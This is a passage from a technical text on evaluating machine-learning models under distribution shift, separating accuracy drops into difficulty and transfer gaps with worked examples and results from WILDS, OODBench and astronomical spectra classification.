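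In this case there is direct evidence that missing training data caused much of the error. When Li and colleagues added 50 alloys from the isolated cluster to the training set of a random forest, its average error fell from 0.38 to 0.13 electronvolts per atom. Adding 50 alloys drawn at random from the whole test set reduced it only to 0.27. If the alloys in the cluster had been inherently hard to predict, adding 50 of them could not have reduced the error so much.

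### From elements to ranges

Removing every example with some value of an attribute does not necessarily remove the inputs that resemble those examples. This applies to S/N and contrast, which are ranges, as well as to elements and crystal symmetries, which are categories. The 85% figure, however, does not carry over to S/N and contrast. Most elements have neighbours on several sides in the periodic table, and when whole rows were held out, the models tended to do best on the middle rows, where they could learn from the rows above and below. The weakest spectra are at the end of a range, so their only neighbours are stronger spectra.

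Training coverage also falls off gradually below the S/N cut-off, so a single accuracy for the whole bin mixes familiar and unfamiliar spectra. Plotting accuracy against S/N within the bin, for both the model and a reference model, would be more informative because it would show where the two models' accuracies diverge.

The held-out range can also be a range of label values. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) distinguishes a split that holds out structural groups from one that holds out materials whose formation energy is outside the training range. In the second split, the test materials belong to structural groups seen in training, but the correct predictions are new. Binning on an attribute closely tied to the label, such as tumour size when the task is to predict tumour stage, can also hold out a range of labels without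 the designer intending it.

Later work on materials has tried to build splits whose test data is more reliably new to the model. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that holding out whole clusters of similar materials may still leave related structures in the training set, because the clusters are based on global descriptions of each material. It proposes clustering by the arrangement of atoms around each atom instead, which is closer to what graph networks use.

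Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, applied both ways of measuring overlap to graph networks. They combined five properties, four networks and fifteen splits, such as oxides against all other materials, and kept the 264 combinations with enough data. In 111 of these, the network's error was no larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials, which fits the finding that many such groups are not meaningfully new. Fifteen methods that flag unusual inputs, many of them based on distance or density, had an average area under the curve between 0.50 and 0.53. Classifiers trained to separate the two groups reached about 0.60 for refractive index and shear modulus, and about 0.50 for the other three properties.

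Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first two tasks, the detectors miss a difference that the networks' features contain, while in the other three the features contain no difference to detect. The second case can also mean that the group is familiar to the network, even when its chemical composition is clearly different. But the result is puzzling, because shear modulus and bulk modulus both measure stiffness, yet the classifiers found a difference for the first and none for the second. It would also be surprising if a network could predict formation energies while retaining no information about whether a material contains oxygen. Until someone explains this, the values near 0.50 are weak evidence of coverage. A firmer result comes from the 153 combinations in which the error grew. One distance-based detector worked better the more the error grew, and this growth accounted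 for 45% of the variation in the detector's success.

### Models with earlier training

All of this assumes that the training data are known. Researchers now often take a network that others have pretrained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. Holding a bin out of the smaller dataset does not remove it from the larger one. A network fine-tuned only on low-contrast scans may have been pretrained on millions of high-contrast photographs.

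A high score on the held-out bin may then reflect earlier exposure, and a low score is harder to attribute to unfamiliar inputs. The fine-tuning data certainly lacked the link between those inputs and the new labels, such as how a monkey's neurons respond to high-contrast pictures. To separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of this missing link, a researcher could train the same network from scratch on the training bins alone and compare its drop in score with the pretrained network's.

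When the earlier training data are public, researchers can check whether they contain the test examples. In their 2022 study, Li and colleagues found that 2,261 of the 7,800 alloys of interest in the later database were already in the 2018 version, and they tested only on the rest.

It is much harder to show that a held-out bin is new to a model trained on a huge collection of images and text. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) made an unusually thorough attempt in *OODBench*. Their test set contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an everyday or street scene, and they chose objects that other models had trouble matching to the picture. To show that these picture-object pairs are new, they found 50 open models whose documented training data included COCO, a common collection of photographs. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training pictures and checked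 whether any text paired with a picture in the models' training data mentioned the selected object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of the pairs. Only 27 models met a 2% limit.

The check establishes less than Lin and colleagues conclude from it. The models had trained on these same photographs, paired with texts that left out certain objects. The texts of many other pictures may name the same kinds of object. The 50 models also include many sizes and versions from the same families, so they amount to far fewer than 50 independent cases.

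Lin and colleagues infer that the test set is also new to models with secret training data, such as GPT-4o, because those models' accuracy fell by about as much as that of open models. But a drop in accuracy cannot establish that the inputs are new if novelty is meant to explain the drop.

### Test sets chosen by a model's score

OODBench is one of several test sets in which the recorded attribute is a score computed by another model. This score is meant to identify unusual examples better than a simple attribute such as length, but it may also select examples that are difficult in general.

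In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) sorted sentences by their probability under GPT-2, an early language model, and put the least probable in the test set. In the main version, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset, scoring each sentence with a model that had not been fine-tuned on it. The three tasks were turning questions into database queries (Spider), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They also trained on the improbable sentences and tested on the probable ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

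| Task and model | Random split | Tested on improbable sentences | Tested on probable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.9 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.8 |

In both directions, the test sentences come from a range of scores absent from training, but accuracy fell in only one. A new range of scores is therefore not enough to cause a drop. One explanation is that probable sentences are easier. Another is that improbable sentences are more varied, so training on them covers the probable ones, but training on probable sentences doesn't cover the improbable ones. In that case, novelty would still explain the drop. We can't tell from the reversed splits which explanation is right.

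Two further results suggest that the held-out examples are partly new to the model and partly just harder. Queries in Spider are rated easy, medium, hard or extra hard. On a version of the split made with GPT-2 without fine-tuning, accuracy on the development data was 64.8%, against 80.6% for a random split. Reweighting the random split to the same mix of ratings lowered its accuracy only to 77.2%, so the ratings account for about a fifth of the drop. However, the ratings are coarse and describe the query rather than the wording of the question. On SNLI, people's accuracy also fell by 5.1 points, from 88.7% to 83.6%, while ELECTRA-large's fell by 8.4 points. People had not been trained on a set with improbable sentences removed, so their drop suggests that the held-out examples are harder or more ambiguous.

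Godbole and Jia write that none of their examples is truly out-of-distribution, since all were collected in the same way. For Spider, they moved examples between the training and test sets until every basic element of the test queries also appeared in training.

GPT-2's score mostly reflects how unusual a sentence is, whereas the score in OODBench is closer to a measure of error. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, rate how well the name of an object matches a picture that contains it. Lin and colleagues select the pair if the rating is very low or if another name gets a higher one. A small traffic cone in a crowded street can be selected just because a bus is more conspicuous. Because the score reflects whether a model recognises the correct answer, similar models are almost guaranteed to be less accurate on the selected pairs. Lin and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o was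 right on 92% of the ordinary pairs and 65% of those that both scoring models had flagged, and most of the others dropped by 20 to 30 points.

Lin and colleagues deny that their flagged examples are merely hard. They used an object detector to collect a set of hard examples from COCO, then compared nine models on that set and on their flagged COCO pairs. Only 206 of the 5,079 flagged pairs, about 4%, were also in the detector's set. The models' scores fell by widely varying amounts on the detector's examples, from 6 points for Gemini to over 30 for some others, but by more similar amounts on the flagged pairs. Lin and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a distribution shift.

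But small or half-hidden objects would also cause similar drops in all models, because the pictures would contain too little information. The low overlap shows only that a detector and a model that matches pictures to words have trouble with different things. Unfamiliarity also can't account for the whole drop, since asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the flagged pairs from 64% to 73% without any new training data. Fine-tuning one of the models on some of the flagged pairs would be a more direct test. Its accuracy on the rest should recover if they were merely unfamiliar, but stay low if the pictures show too little of the objects.

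## Whether the held-out bin is simply harder

Training on part of a test bin and testing on the rest also works for telescope spectra. The invented classifier scored 92% on strong spectra and 74% on weak ones. Suppose an astronomer adds some weak spectra to its training data and retrains it. If it now scores 90% on other weak spectra, most of the 18-point drop came from the missing training data. If it scores 75%, it probably had little to gain from that data, which casts doubt on the second premise of the argument for "not robust", that the bin is no harder in itself.

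This premise is most doubtful when the attribute is signal strength. Two kinds of object may differ only in a faint spectral line, and when the noise is much larger than the line, no amount of training can recover the difference.

### Attainable accuracy and the two gaps

The best guess for an input is its most probable label, so the attainable accuracy of a bin, the best that any classifier could reach on it, is the average probability of that label:

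attainable accuracy = average over the bin of max_y P(Y = y | X)

If a spectrum has a 70% chance of coming from a galaxy given all the data in it, an ideal classifier will still misclassify about 30% of such spectra.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real data, so researchers estimate what is attainable with a reference model, which has trained on the test bin too. Let M be the model trained without the test bin, R the reference model, and A(model, bin) a model's accuracy on unseen examples from a bin. Then:

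accuracy drop = A(M, training bins) − A(M, test bin)

difficulty gap = A(R, training bins) − A(R, test bin)

transfer gap = A(R, test bin) − A(M, test bin)

The difficulty gap and the transfer gap add up to A(R, training bins) − A(M, test bin). That equals the accuracy drop if R and M are equally accurate on the training bins. If they aren't, a remainder is left over:

accuracy drop = difficulty gap + transfer gap + [A(M, training bins) − A(R, training bins)]

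The remainder is positive when the reference model does worse than M on the training bins, for instance because it was trained on fewer examples from those bins.

### A drop with no failure to generalise

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees a single feature, which is the label plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The feature's values form two bell curves of equal width, centred on +1 and −1. They cross at zero whatever σ is, so the best rule is always to predict +1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones. The rule fails only when the noise pushes the feature across zero, which takes a deviation of more than 1/σ standard deviations in the wrong direction. Therefore:

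accuracy = Φ(1/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At σ = 1 the accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, and at σ = 2 it is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

A classifier trained only at σ = 1 and one trained only at σ = 2 both learn to put the threshold at zero, so the transfer gap is zero. The 15-point drop in accuracy is entirely due to the σ = 2 data being harder.

The classifier's confidence does not carry over as well. The probability of the label +1 given a feature value x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)). For x = 1 that is 88% at σ = 1 but only 62% at σ = 2, so a classifier trained on the cleaner data will be overconfident on the noisier data, even though no other rule would get more labels right. A change in noise therefore isn't pure covariate shift, because P(Y|X) changes too.

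### A drop with both causes

Now suppose there are two features, each equal to the label plus its own independent noise. In the clean bin the noises have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and in the noisy bin 2 and 1, so only the first feature gets worse. The classifier multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂, adds them up and predicts the sign of the sum. When the label is +1, the sum has a mean of w₁ + w₂ and a standard deviation of √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²), which gives:

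accuracy = Φ( (w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²) )

This is highest when each feature's weight is proportional to 1/σ², so the best weights are (4, 1) in the clean bin and (0.25, 1) in the noisy one.

- Clean-trained weights on the clean bin: 5 / √(16 × 0.25 + 1) = 5 / √5 = 2.24, and Φ(2.24) is 98.7%.
- Clean-trained weights on the noisy bin: 5 / √(16 × 4 + 1) = 5 / √65 = 0.62, and Φ(0.62) is 73.2%.
- Best weights on the noisy bin: 1.25 / √(0.0625 × 4 + 1) = 1.25 / √1.25 = 1.12, and Φ(1.12) is 86.8%.

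The accuracy drop is 98.7 − 73.2 = 25.5 points. Of these, 98.7 − 86.8 = 11.9 points come from difficulty, which no choice of weights could avoid. The other 86.8 − 73.2 = 13.6 points are the transfer gap, which arises because the clean-trained classifier still relies mainly on the first feature, which is now the worse of the two.

When the held-out bin is the easier one, a model can fail to generalise without any drop in accuracy. With training on the noisy bin and testing on the clean one, the weights (0.25, 1) score 86.8% on the noisy bin and 89.3% on the clean one, so accuracy rises by 2.4 points. But the best weights for the clean bin would score 98.7% on it, which leaves a transfer gap of 9.5 points.

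The split into 11.9 and 13.6 points assumes a reference model that uses different pairs of weights for clean and noisy examples, so the model has to know the noise level or estimate it from the input. If the reference model is limited to one pair of weights and trains on equal numbers of examples from both bins, its best weights are about (0.64, 1), which score about 94% on the clean bin and 84% on the noisy one. The measured transfer gap is then about 11 points instead of 13.6, and the remainder is nearly 5 points.

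### Weak radio signals

Noise can make radio signals much harder to classify. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) presents a classifier that identifies a signal's modulation, the way the transmitter encodes data in the wave. It estimates the quality of the channel and uses the estimate to choose between specialised sub-models. On RadioML 2016.10a, a standard collection of signals, it was right 66.1% of the time overall but only 43.4% of the time between −20 and −2 decibels, where the noise is 1.6 to 100 times as powerful as the signal. If every noise level is equally common in the test set, its accuracy at 0 decibels and above must be about 89%.

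This is a sliced evaluation because the training data included weak signals, so the difference of about 45 points estimates the difficulty gap. A drop of that size after holding out the weak signals from training would not yet be evidence of a failure to generalise.

*Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks* (2026) attributes the loss to noise distorting the signal's amplitude and phase until different modulations produce similar features. BPSK, which uses two phases, stays recognisable at noise levels where 16PSK, whose sixteen phases are closer together, does not. A noisy bin can therefore be much harder for some classes than for others.

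A drop on noisier data is not always caused by the data being harder, though. For the emission-line spectra described earlier, the network trained at an S/N of 100 had a transfer gap of 0.26 at an S/N of 20, where the weak signal could have seemed enough to explain the drop.

### Which accuracy to compare with

The accuracy drop is usually calculated by comparing one model's results on two different test sets. Koh and colleagues argue in *WILDS* that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the shift, and that in-distribution performance should be measured on the test distribution instead. Their example is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. It is trained on European fields and tested on fields in North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the test regions have denser fields, accuracy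 there would be lower even for a model trained on them.

They describe three main comparisons:

- Train-to-train: train on the training distribution and compare accuracy on new examples from it with accuracy on the test distribution. This is the ordinary accuracy drop. It needs no extra training, but it mixes difficulty with transfer.
- Test-to-test: train a second model on the test distribution alone and compare the two models on the same test examples. This isolates the shift but needs as much labelled data from the test distribution as the first model had from its own.
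- Mixed-to-test: train the second model on a mixture of both distributions and compare the two models on the same test examples. It needs less new data, but the second model has to fit both distributions at once.

In the last two, the second model is a reference model and the difference is a transfer gap. Koh and colleagues consider train-to-train acceptable when the training and test domains are interchangeable. For example, they assigned hundreds of wildlife cameras to training or testing at random, so neither group should be harder. A bin cut at an S/N of 20 is the opposite extreme, because the cut-off sorts examples by something that affects difficulty.

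The choice changes the measured gap considerably for four of the ten datasets. Each cell gives the in-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy of the model trained without the test domains, in percentage points.

| Task and shift | Train-to-train | Mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new continents | 77.1 − 51.2 = 25.9 | 63.3 − 49.6 = 13.7 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 | 82.9 − 71.0 = 11.9 |
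| Land use from satellites, later years (worst region) | 58.3 − 32.3 = 26.0 | 48.6 − 32.3 = 16.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | 35.9 − 29.9 = 6.0 | 39.8 − 29.9 = 9.9 |

The gap shrinks by a third to a half in the first three rows and grows in the last. Koh and colleagues trace the growth mainly to the mix of cell types. The test batches contain slightly fewer cells of a rare type that the network does badly on. This makes them a little easier, so the ordinary accuracy drop understates the effect of the shift.

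The main results table in *WILDS* uses the mixed-to-test figure for some datasets and the train-to-train figure for others, including the tumour data. Readers therefore can't use the gaps in that table to rank the datasets by how badly models transfer.

### Splitting real accuracy drops

Fully separating difficulty from transfer requires four accuracies, because the reference model must also be tested on the training domains. Koh and colleagues report all four for two of their datasets: the satellite images, and a task in which a network estimates the wealth of African villages from images taken from space. The wealth task is scored by the correlation between estimated and actual wealth rather than by accuracy, and its test villages are in countries missing from the training data.

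| Task | Drop | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use, all regions (points) | 6.7 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Land use, worst region (points) | 26.0 | 8.3 | 16.3 | 1.4 |
| Wealth, rural villages (correlation) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

Transfer accounts for most of the drop in all three rows. For rural villages, the transfer gap is larger than the drop because the reference model also did better in the familiar countries. That model trained on the same number of villages, spread over more countries. The 26-point drop in the worst-region row compares two continents, because the worst region was Europe in the older images and Africa in the newer ones. In Africa alone, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 32.3%.

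The wheat result is less clear. The reference model scored 63.3% on the new continents, well below the 77.1% the original model scored in Europe. This is hard to reconcile with Koh and colleagues' general conclusion that their test sets are not intrinsically harder. Perhaps about half of the drop on wheat is due to harder test images, but the share could be smaller, because the reference model was trained on few photographs from the new continents.

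Their results for single photography sessions show that accuracy on unseen data can be misleading. The original model scored 16.0% on a session in Arizona and 53.2% on one in Kansas, but the transfer gaps were nearly the same, at 18.7 and 20.3 points, because the reference model scored 34.7% and 73.5%. The Arizona photographs have harsh contrast and many heads hidden under leaves, and they are hard for both models. On a session in Saskatchewan, the reference model scored 78.3% and the original model scored only 1.2 points lower.

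### Low scores with little to gain from training

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets they left out of their collection. Two are useful here because their reference models were trained only on the test group.

The first dataset records New York police stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict which of them had one. The measure is precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had a weapon, at a threshold that finds 60% of all weapons. A model trained on everyone had a precision of 0.362 for white pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. Training on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, gave 0.131, so a shortage of training data on Black pedestrians, who were already well represented, did not cause the low precision. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.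 A simpler reason is that the Black pedestrians whom the police stopped were one-fifth as likely to have a weapon, and precision falls when there are fewer weapons to find, even if the model ranks people equally well.

The second dataset records where a protein called JUND attaches to DNA in different types of cell. The score is average precision, which is high when the model ranks true binding sites above other places. With one cell type held out at a time, the model scored 27.2 on MCF-7, a line of breast cancer cells, and 30.5 on HepG2, a line of liver cancer cells. Models trained on other chromosomes from the same cell type scored 31.1 on MCF-7 and 72.1 on HepG2. So although the held-out scores are similar, the transfer gap is about 4 points for MCF-7 and 42 for HepG2. Part of the reason MCF-7 is hard may be that JUND binds at only about half as many places there, which lowers average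 precision in the same way as the scarcity of weapons.

### What a reference model cannot settle

Training a reference model requires labelled examples from the test bin, and researchers often hold out a bin because such examples are scarce. An observatory with no labelled weak spectra cannot train a reference model on them, although it can add noise to strong spectra whose labels it knows. Examples used for training also can't be used for testing. In the wheat comparison, training the reference model used half of the test photographs, leaving 720 spread over 21 sessions. Statistical methods such as DISDE can split a performance drop into parts without a reference model, but they depend on inputs that the two bins have in common.

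The size and make-up of the training data also matter. Koh and colleagues usually swapped examples instead of adding them, so that both models trained on the same number. Even so, only about a quarter of the reference model's wheat photographs came from the new continents, or roughly 34 per session. For the tumour task, they added one tissue slide from the new hospital to the reference model's thirty from the old ones.

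For these reasons a reference model gives only a lower bound on the attainable accuracy. If it scores 63.3%, a larger network or more photographs might still reach 75%. A large transfer gap is therefore good evidence that the original model falls short of what is possible, but a small gap may mean only that the reference model is poor too. There is other evidence that the bound is too low for the tumour task. Earlier researchers had closed the gap between hospitals on a similar dataset by varying the colours of the training images to imitate different stains, which suggests that the new hospital's slides are not much harder.

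In the JUND results, models trained and tested on a single cell type scored 62.4, averaged over cell types, while models trained and tested on mixtures scored 54.1. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network, or its input, is too limited to describe all the cell types together. If so, a reference model trained on a mixture would underestimate the attainable performance, as the single pair of weights did in the two-feature example.

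A reference model can also have an unfair advantage. Each well of cells in the laboratory dataset was photographed at two places. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the two pictures into the training set and tested on the other, so the reference model was trained and tested on the same wells. All the cells in a well received the same genetic treatment, so the model could identify the treatment by recognising the well. Some of the 9.9 points may come from this rather than from familiarity with the batch.

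A transfer gap is a difference between two trained models, so it varies by chance with the training runs of both. Over ten training runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.8 points for the tumour reference model and 6.3 for the original model. The average gap of 11.9 points has a standard error of about 3.7, so it is probably real, but a single run of each model could have shown no gap or a much larger one.

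A classical estimator can sometimes serve as the reference instead of a network trained on the test bin. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how transformers, the networks behind most language models, predict further values of a function from example points in their input. Their predictions collapsed when the inputs or outputs covered a wider range than in training. Classical estimators solved some of the same problems exactly, so the input contained enough information and difficulty could not explain the transformers' failure on those problems. This is stronger evidence than a trained reference model can give, but it is available only for problems with a known solution.

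### When difficulty is the attribute

Researchers who study language models sometimes sort questions by difficulty, train on easy ones and test on hard ones. The held-out questions are then harder by design, so a drop in accuracy is very weak evidence by itself that a model lacks robustness. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) nevertheless defines its "generalization gap" as accuracy on problems of the trained difficulties minus accuracy on harder ones. An appendix reports that the models' accuracy generally fell with difficulty even before this training, so part of the gap is not due to which problems the models trained on.

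Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, avoided the problem by testing every model on the same hard questions. They compared a model trained on easy questions with one trained on hard questions and one that had no examples at all:

share of the gap recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

On four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to college mathematics, training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement in accuracy on hard questions that a reference model gained from training on hard ones. Accuracy fell substantially as the questions got harder, but training on hard questions would not have helped much more than training on easy ones.

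Readers need the accuracies to interpret the ratio. If a model scores 50% untrained, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training achieves 80% of the gain from hard training, and the transfer gap is 2 points. If the scores are 50%, 51% and 52%, the ratio is only 50%, even though the transfer gap is smaller, at 1 point.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))). They sorted each of six datasets by difficulty into ten equal bins, trained on one bin at a time, and measured how much this improved accuracy on the other bins. The gains were largest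 in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes becoming losses.

They suggest that earlier studies were too optimistic because people's ideas of difficulty poorly match what is hard for language models. In one set of mathematics problems, for instance, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of −0.08 with their measure of difficulty. So a bin that people consider hard may contain many questions that are easy for models.

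But the two studies also measure different things. Subtracting the untrained model's accuracy on the same bin removes much of the effect of difficulty, but measuring a transfer gap also requires the results of training and testing on the same bin, which Kordi and colleagues left out. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin changed accuracy on the others very little. Each of those bins holds only 117 questions, so training on the test bin might have changed accuracy just as little, in which case there was no gain to transfer. The losses are firmer evidence, because where training on a distant bin made a model worse, the untrained model had already reached a higher accuracy on the test bin.

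A comparison can also control for difficulty by keeping the test set fixed and shifting the training set. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) does this with tables of data about people. In predicting who has a high income, a model trained on a representative sample had an area under the curve of 0.809, and one trained on a shifted sample had 0.414, which is worse than guessing. For heart failure, the figures were 0.849 and 0.746. Difficulty cannot explain these differences, because both models in each pair were tested on the same data. But the test set covers the whole population, so each score averages over people who resemble the shifted training sample and people who don't.

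The theory behind *OODBench*, by contrast, gives a reason to expect the held-out images to be harder. Lin and colleagues derive that when an object is in the background or has an unusual form, the right description is more uncertain even after someone has seen the picture. This generally lowers the best accuracy that can be attained.

### Accuracy as a curve over difficulty

A single accuracy depends on how many hard examples a test set happens to contain. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty instead. If p(h) is the share of test examples with difficulty h, and A(h) is the model's accuracy on them, then:

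overall accuracy = Σₕ p(h) × A(h)

A test set with more hard examples changes p(h) but not the curve A(h), as long as examples of the same difficulty are of the same kind in both sets.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They measured a picture's difficulty by the average error of a group of existing models and made a harder dataset in which half the pictures were among the hardest available. A convolutional network trained and tested on the original data scored 77.1%, and one trained and tested on the harder data scored 69.1%. But the second network scored 76.7% on the original test pictures, so nearly all of the difference came from the mix of pictures in the test set. Reweighting the second network's curve to the original mix gave an estimate of 76.4%, within 0.3 points of the measured score.

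The reweighted estimate of accuracy was worse when the typical hard example changed. Balancing the classes among the hard examples in one version of a dataset of clothing pictures changed what a hard example typically looked like. Reweighting then gave an estimated accuracy of 78.8% for a simple network, but its measured accuracy was 75.0%.

Another of their datasets had no pictures from the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale, so in effect it held out an easy bin. Networks trained on it usually did worse in that bin than networks trained on the original data. Plotting the two curves together shows this difference, but comparing each network's own accuracy on easy and hard pictures could have hidden it, as in the reversed two-feature example.

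Curves can also show that neither of two models is better at every level. *Deep Meets Classical* (2026) compares a small neural network with a classifier based on hand-designed statistics, using the same radio signals as before. The network was better on weak signals and the classifier on strong ones, so which has the higher average depends on how many weak signals the test set contains. A model that combined the two learned to change how much weight it gave each as the noise changed, without being given the noise level. The ideal reference model in the two-feature example needs the same ability.

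In the plot suggested earlier for a held-out bin, the vertical distance between the model's curve and the reference model's curve is the transfer gap at each S/N, and the fall of the reference curve shows the difficulty. The horizontal axis can also be a difficulty score computed from other models' errors. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues warn that such a score depends on the models used to compute it. This matters a great deal for held-out bins, because if none of those models trained on weak spectra, their errors will include their own failures to generalise, and unfamiliar spectra will be scored as difficult. The scoring models should therefore be trained on spectra from every bin, and each spectrum should be scored only by models that did not train on it.

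## What else changes from bin to bin

The third premise of the argument for "not robust" is that nothing else that affects accuracy changes with the attribute. The premise fails most simply when the two bins contain the classes in different proportions. For example, a telescope spectrum is weak because the object is faint or far away, or because the telescope observed it only briefly, and stars and galaxies differ in how often this happens. Sorting spectra by S/N therefore also partly sorts them by type of object.

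### A drop from class proportions alone

Suppose a model gets 95% of class A right and 70% of class B, whatever the S/N. If 80% of the strong spectra but only 30% of the weak ones belong to class A, its accuracy in each bin is:

strong bin: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

weak bin: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%

The drop is 12.5 points, although the model recognises each class exactly as well in the weak bin as in the strong one.

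Reweighting removes a drop of this kind. The researcher measures accuracy for each class in each bin, then averages those accuracies using the same class weights in both bins. With equal weights the model scores 82.5% in both, and with the strong bin's proportions it scores 90% in both. The choice of weights matters more when accuracy within a class changes between bins. If the model got 60% of class B right in the weak bin, the reweighted drop would be 2 points with the strong bin's proportions, 5 with equal weights and 7 with the weak bin's proportions. An observatory should use the proportions it expects to see.

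The method needs enough examples of every class in every bin. With 20 weak spectra of class B, the accuracy on that class has a standard error of about 10 points, and if the class has a large weight, most of that error carries over to the total accuracy. If a class is missing from one bin, researchers can compare the bins only on the classes they share.

Replacing accuracy with another score does not necessarily help. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical image classification tasks, gives the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of malignant cases and 90% of benign ones. When the share of malignant cases falls from half to a tenth, its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well predictions and labels agree, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Its accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, because more of the cases are benign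 and it classifies those more accurately.

Such rises also occur in real data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares test accuracy with validation accuracy on eight tasks with shifted data. Test accuracy was higher on six of them, in one case by 63 points. The paper notes that this can happen when the test data favour the majority classes, but class mix is probably not the whole explanation, since the task whose label proportions changed most gained only one point.

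### A different mix calls for a different rule

Class proportions also affect what a model ought to predict. In the earlier example with one noisy feature, the label is +1 or −1, and a classifier with its threshold at zero is right 69.1% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation σ of 2. Suppose that 90% of the noisy examples now have the label +1. A slightly negative value is then still more likely to come from a +1, so the best threshold moves down:

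threshold = −(σ²/2) × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = −4.39

A reference model trained on the noisy bin would learn this threshold and score 90.1%, barely better than always predicting +1. A classifier trained on a clean, balanced bin would keep its threshold at zero and score 69.1%. The transfer gap would be 21 points, compared with zero when the classes were balanced.

Reweighting the two scores would not repair the comparison. The reference model gets over 99% of the +1 examples right but only 4.5% of the −1 examples, so with equal weights it scores 52%, well below the classifier it is meant to benchmark. Researchers can avoid this by training both models on the same class proportions. They can also correct a model's outputs afterwards by multiplying each class's probability by its share in the new bin divided by its share in training, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Barton and colleagues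 suggest this kind of adjustment for surveys in which some classes are known to be rare. In medicine, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) names the decision rule, calibration and performance assessment as the stages that need the most care when a disease becomes more or less common.

### Thirteen kinds of object

The spectra that Barton and colleagues classified show how a class mix that varies with S/N can change the shape of a curve of accuracy against S/N. They took 260,000 spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), each recording brightness at 3,600 wavelengths. Seven of the 13 classes are stars of different temperatures, four are kinds of galaxy, and two are quasars with and without broad spectral lines. They used 70% of the spectra for training and 15% each for validation and testing.

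The classes are balanced overall but not within ranges of S/N. Galaxies and quasars dominate the noisy spectra, and stars dominate the clean ones. To measure the effect, Barton and colleagues calculate a chance level for each S/N:

G = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of class i among the spectra at that S/N, and G is the expected accuracy of someone who ignores the spectrum and guesses each class as often as it occurs. If all 13 classes were equally common, G would be 1/13, or 7.7%. If only the six kinds of galaxy and quasar were present, in equal numbers, G would be 1/6, or 16.7%.

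The accuracy curve described earlier is lowest at an S/N of about 5 and rises again below that for all four methods that Barton and colleagues compared. Noisier spectra cannot contain more information about the objects, and Barton and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller variety of classes at very low S/N, where G is higher.

The explanation is plausible, though G is only a rough guide to how easy a mix of classes is to classify. It understates how well guessing can do. When two classes make up 80% and 20% of the data, G is 68%, but always guessing the more common class is right 80% of the time. G also ignores which classes are present. An even mix of stars and galaxies has the same G as an even mix of starburst and star-forming galaxies, yet the classifier almost never confused stars with galaxies and often confused the two types of galaxy.

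For the same reason, the mix of classes may exaggerate the fall in accuracy as S/N drops from 40 to 5. The noisier spectra include more star-forming galaxies, which the classifier confused with every other kind of galaxy and quasar, partly because some of the definitions overlap. A separate accuracy curve for each class would show how much of the fall is due to noise. The study does list the highest S/N at which each confusion occurred, and the classifier confused stars with galaxies only a few times, always in noisy spectra.

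The problem is clearer in a second dataset of about 200,000 simulated spectra, where the classifier mistook 30% of the red galaxies for bright cluster galaxies. Barton and colleagues attribute this to training classes that contain some of each other's objects. Red galaxies have a mean S/N of only 8.7, so these errors fall mostly at the noisy end of the curve, although noise is not their main cause.

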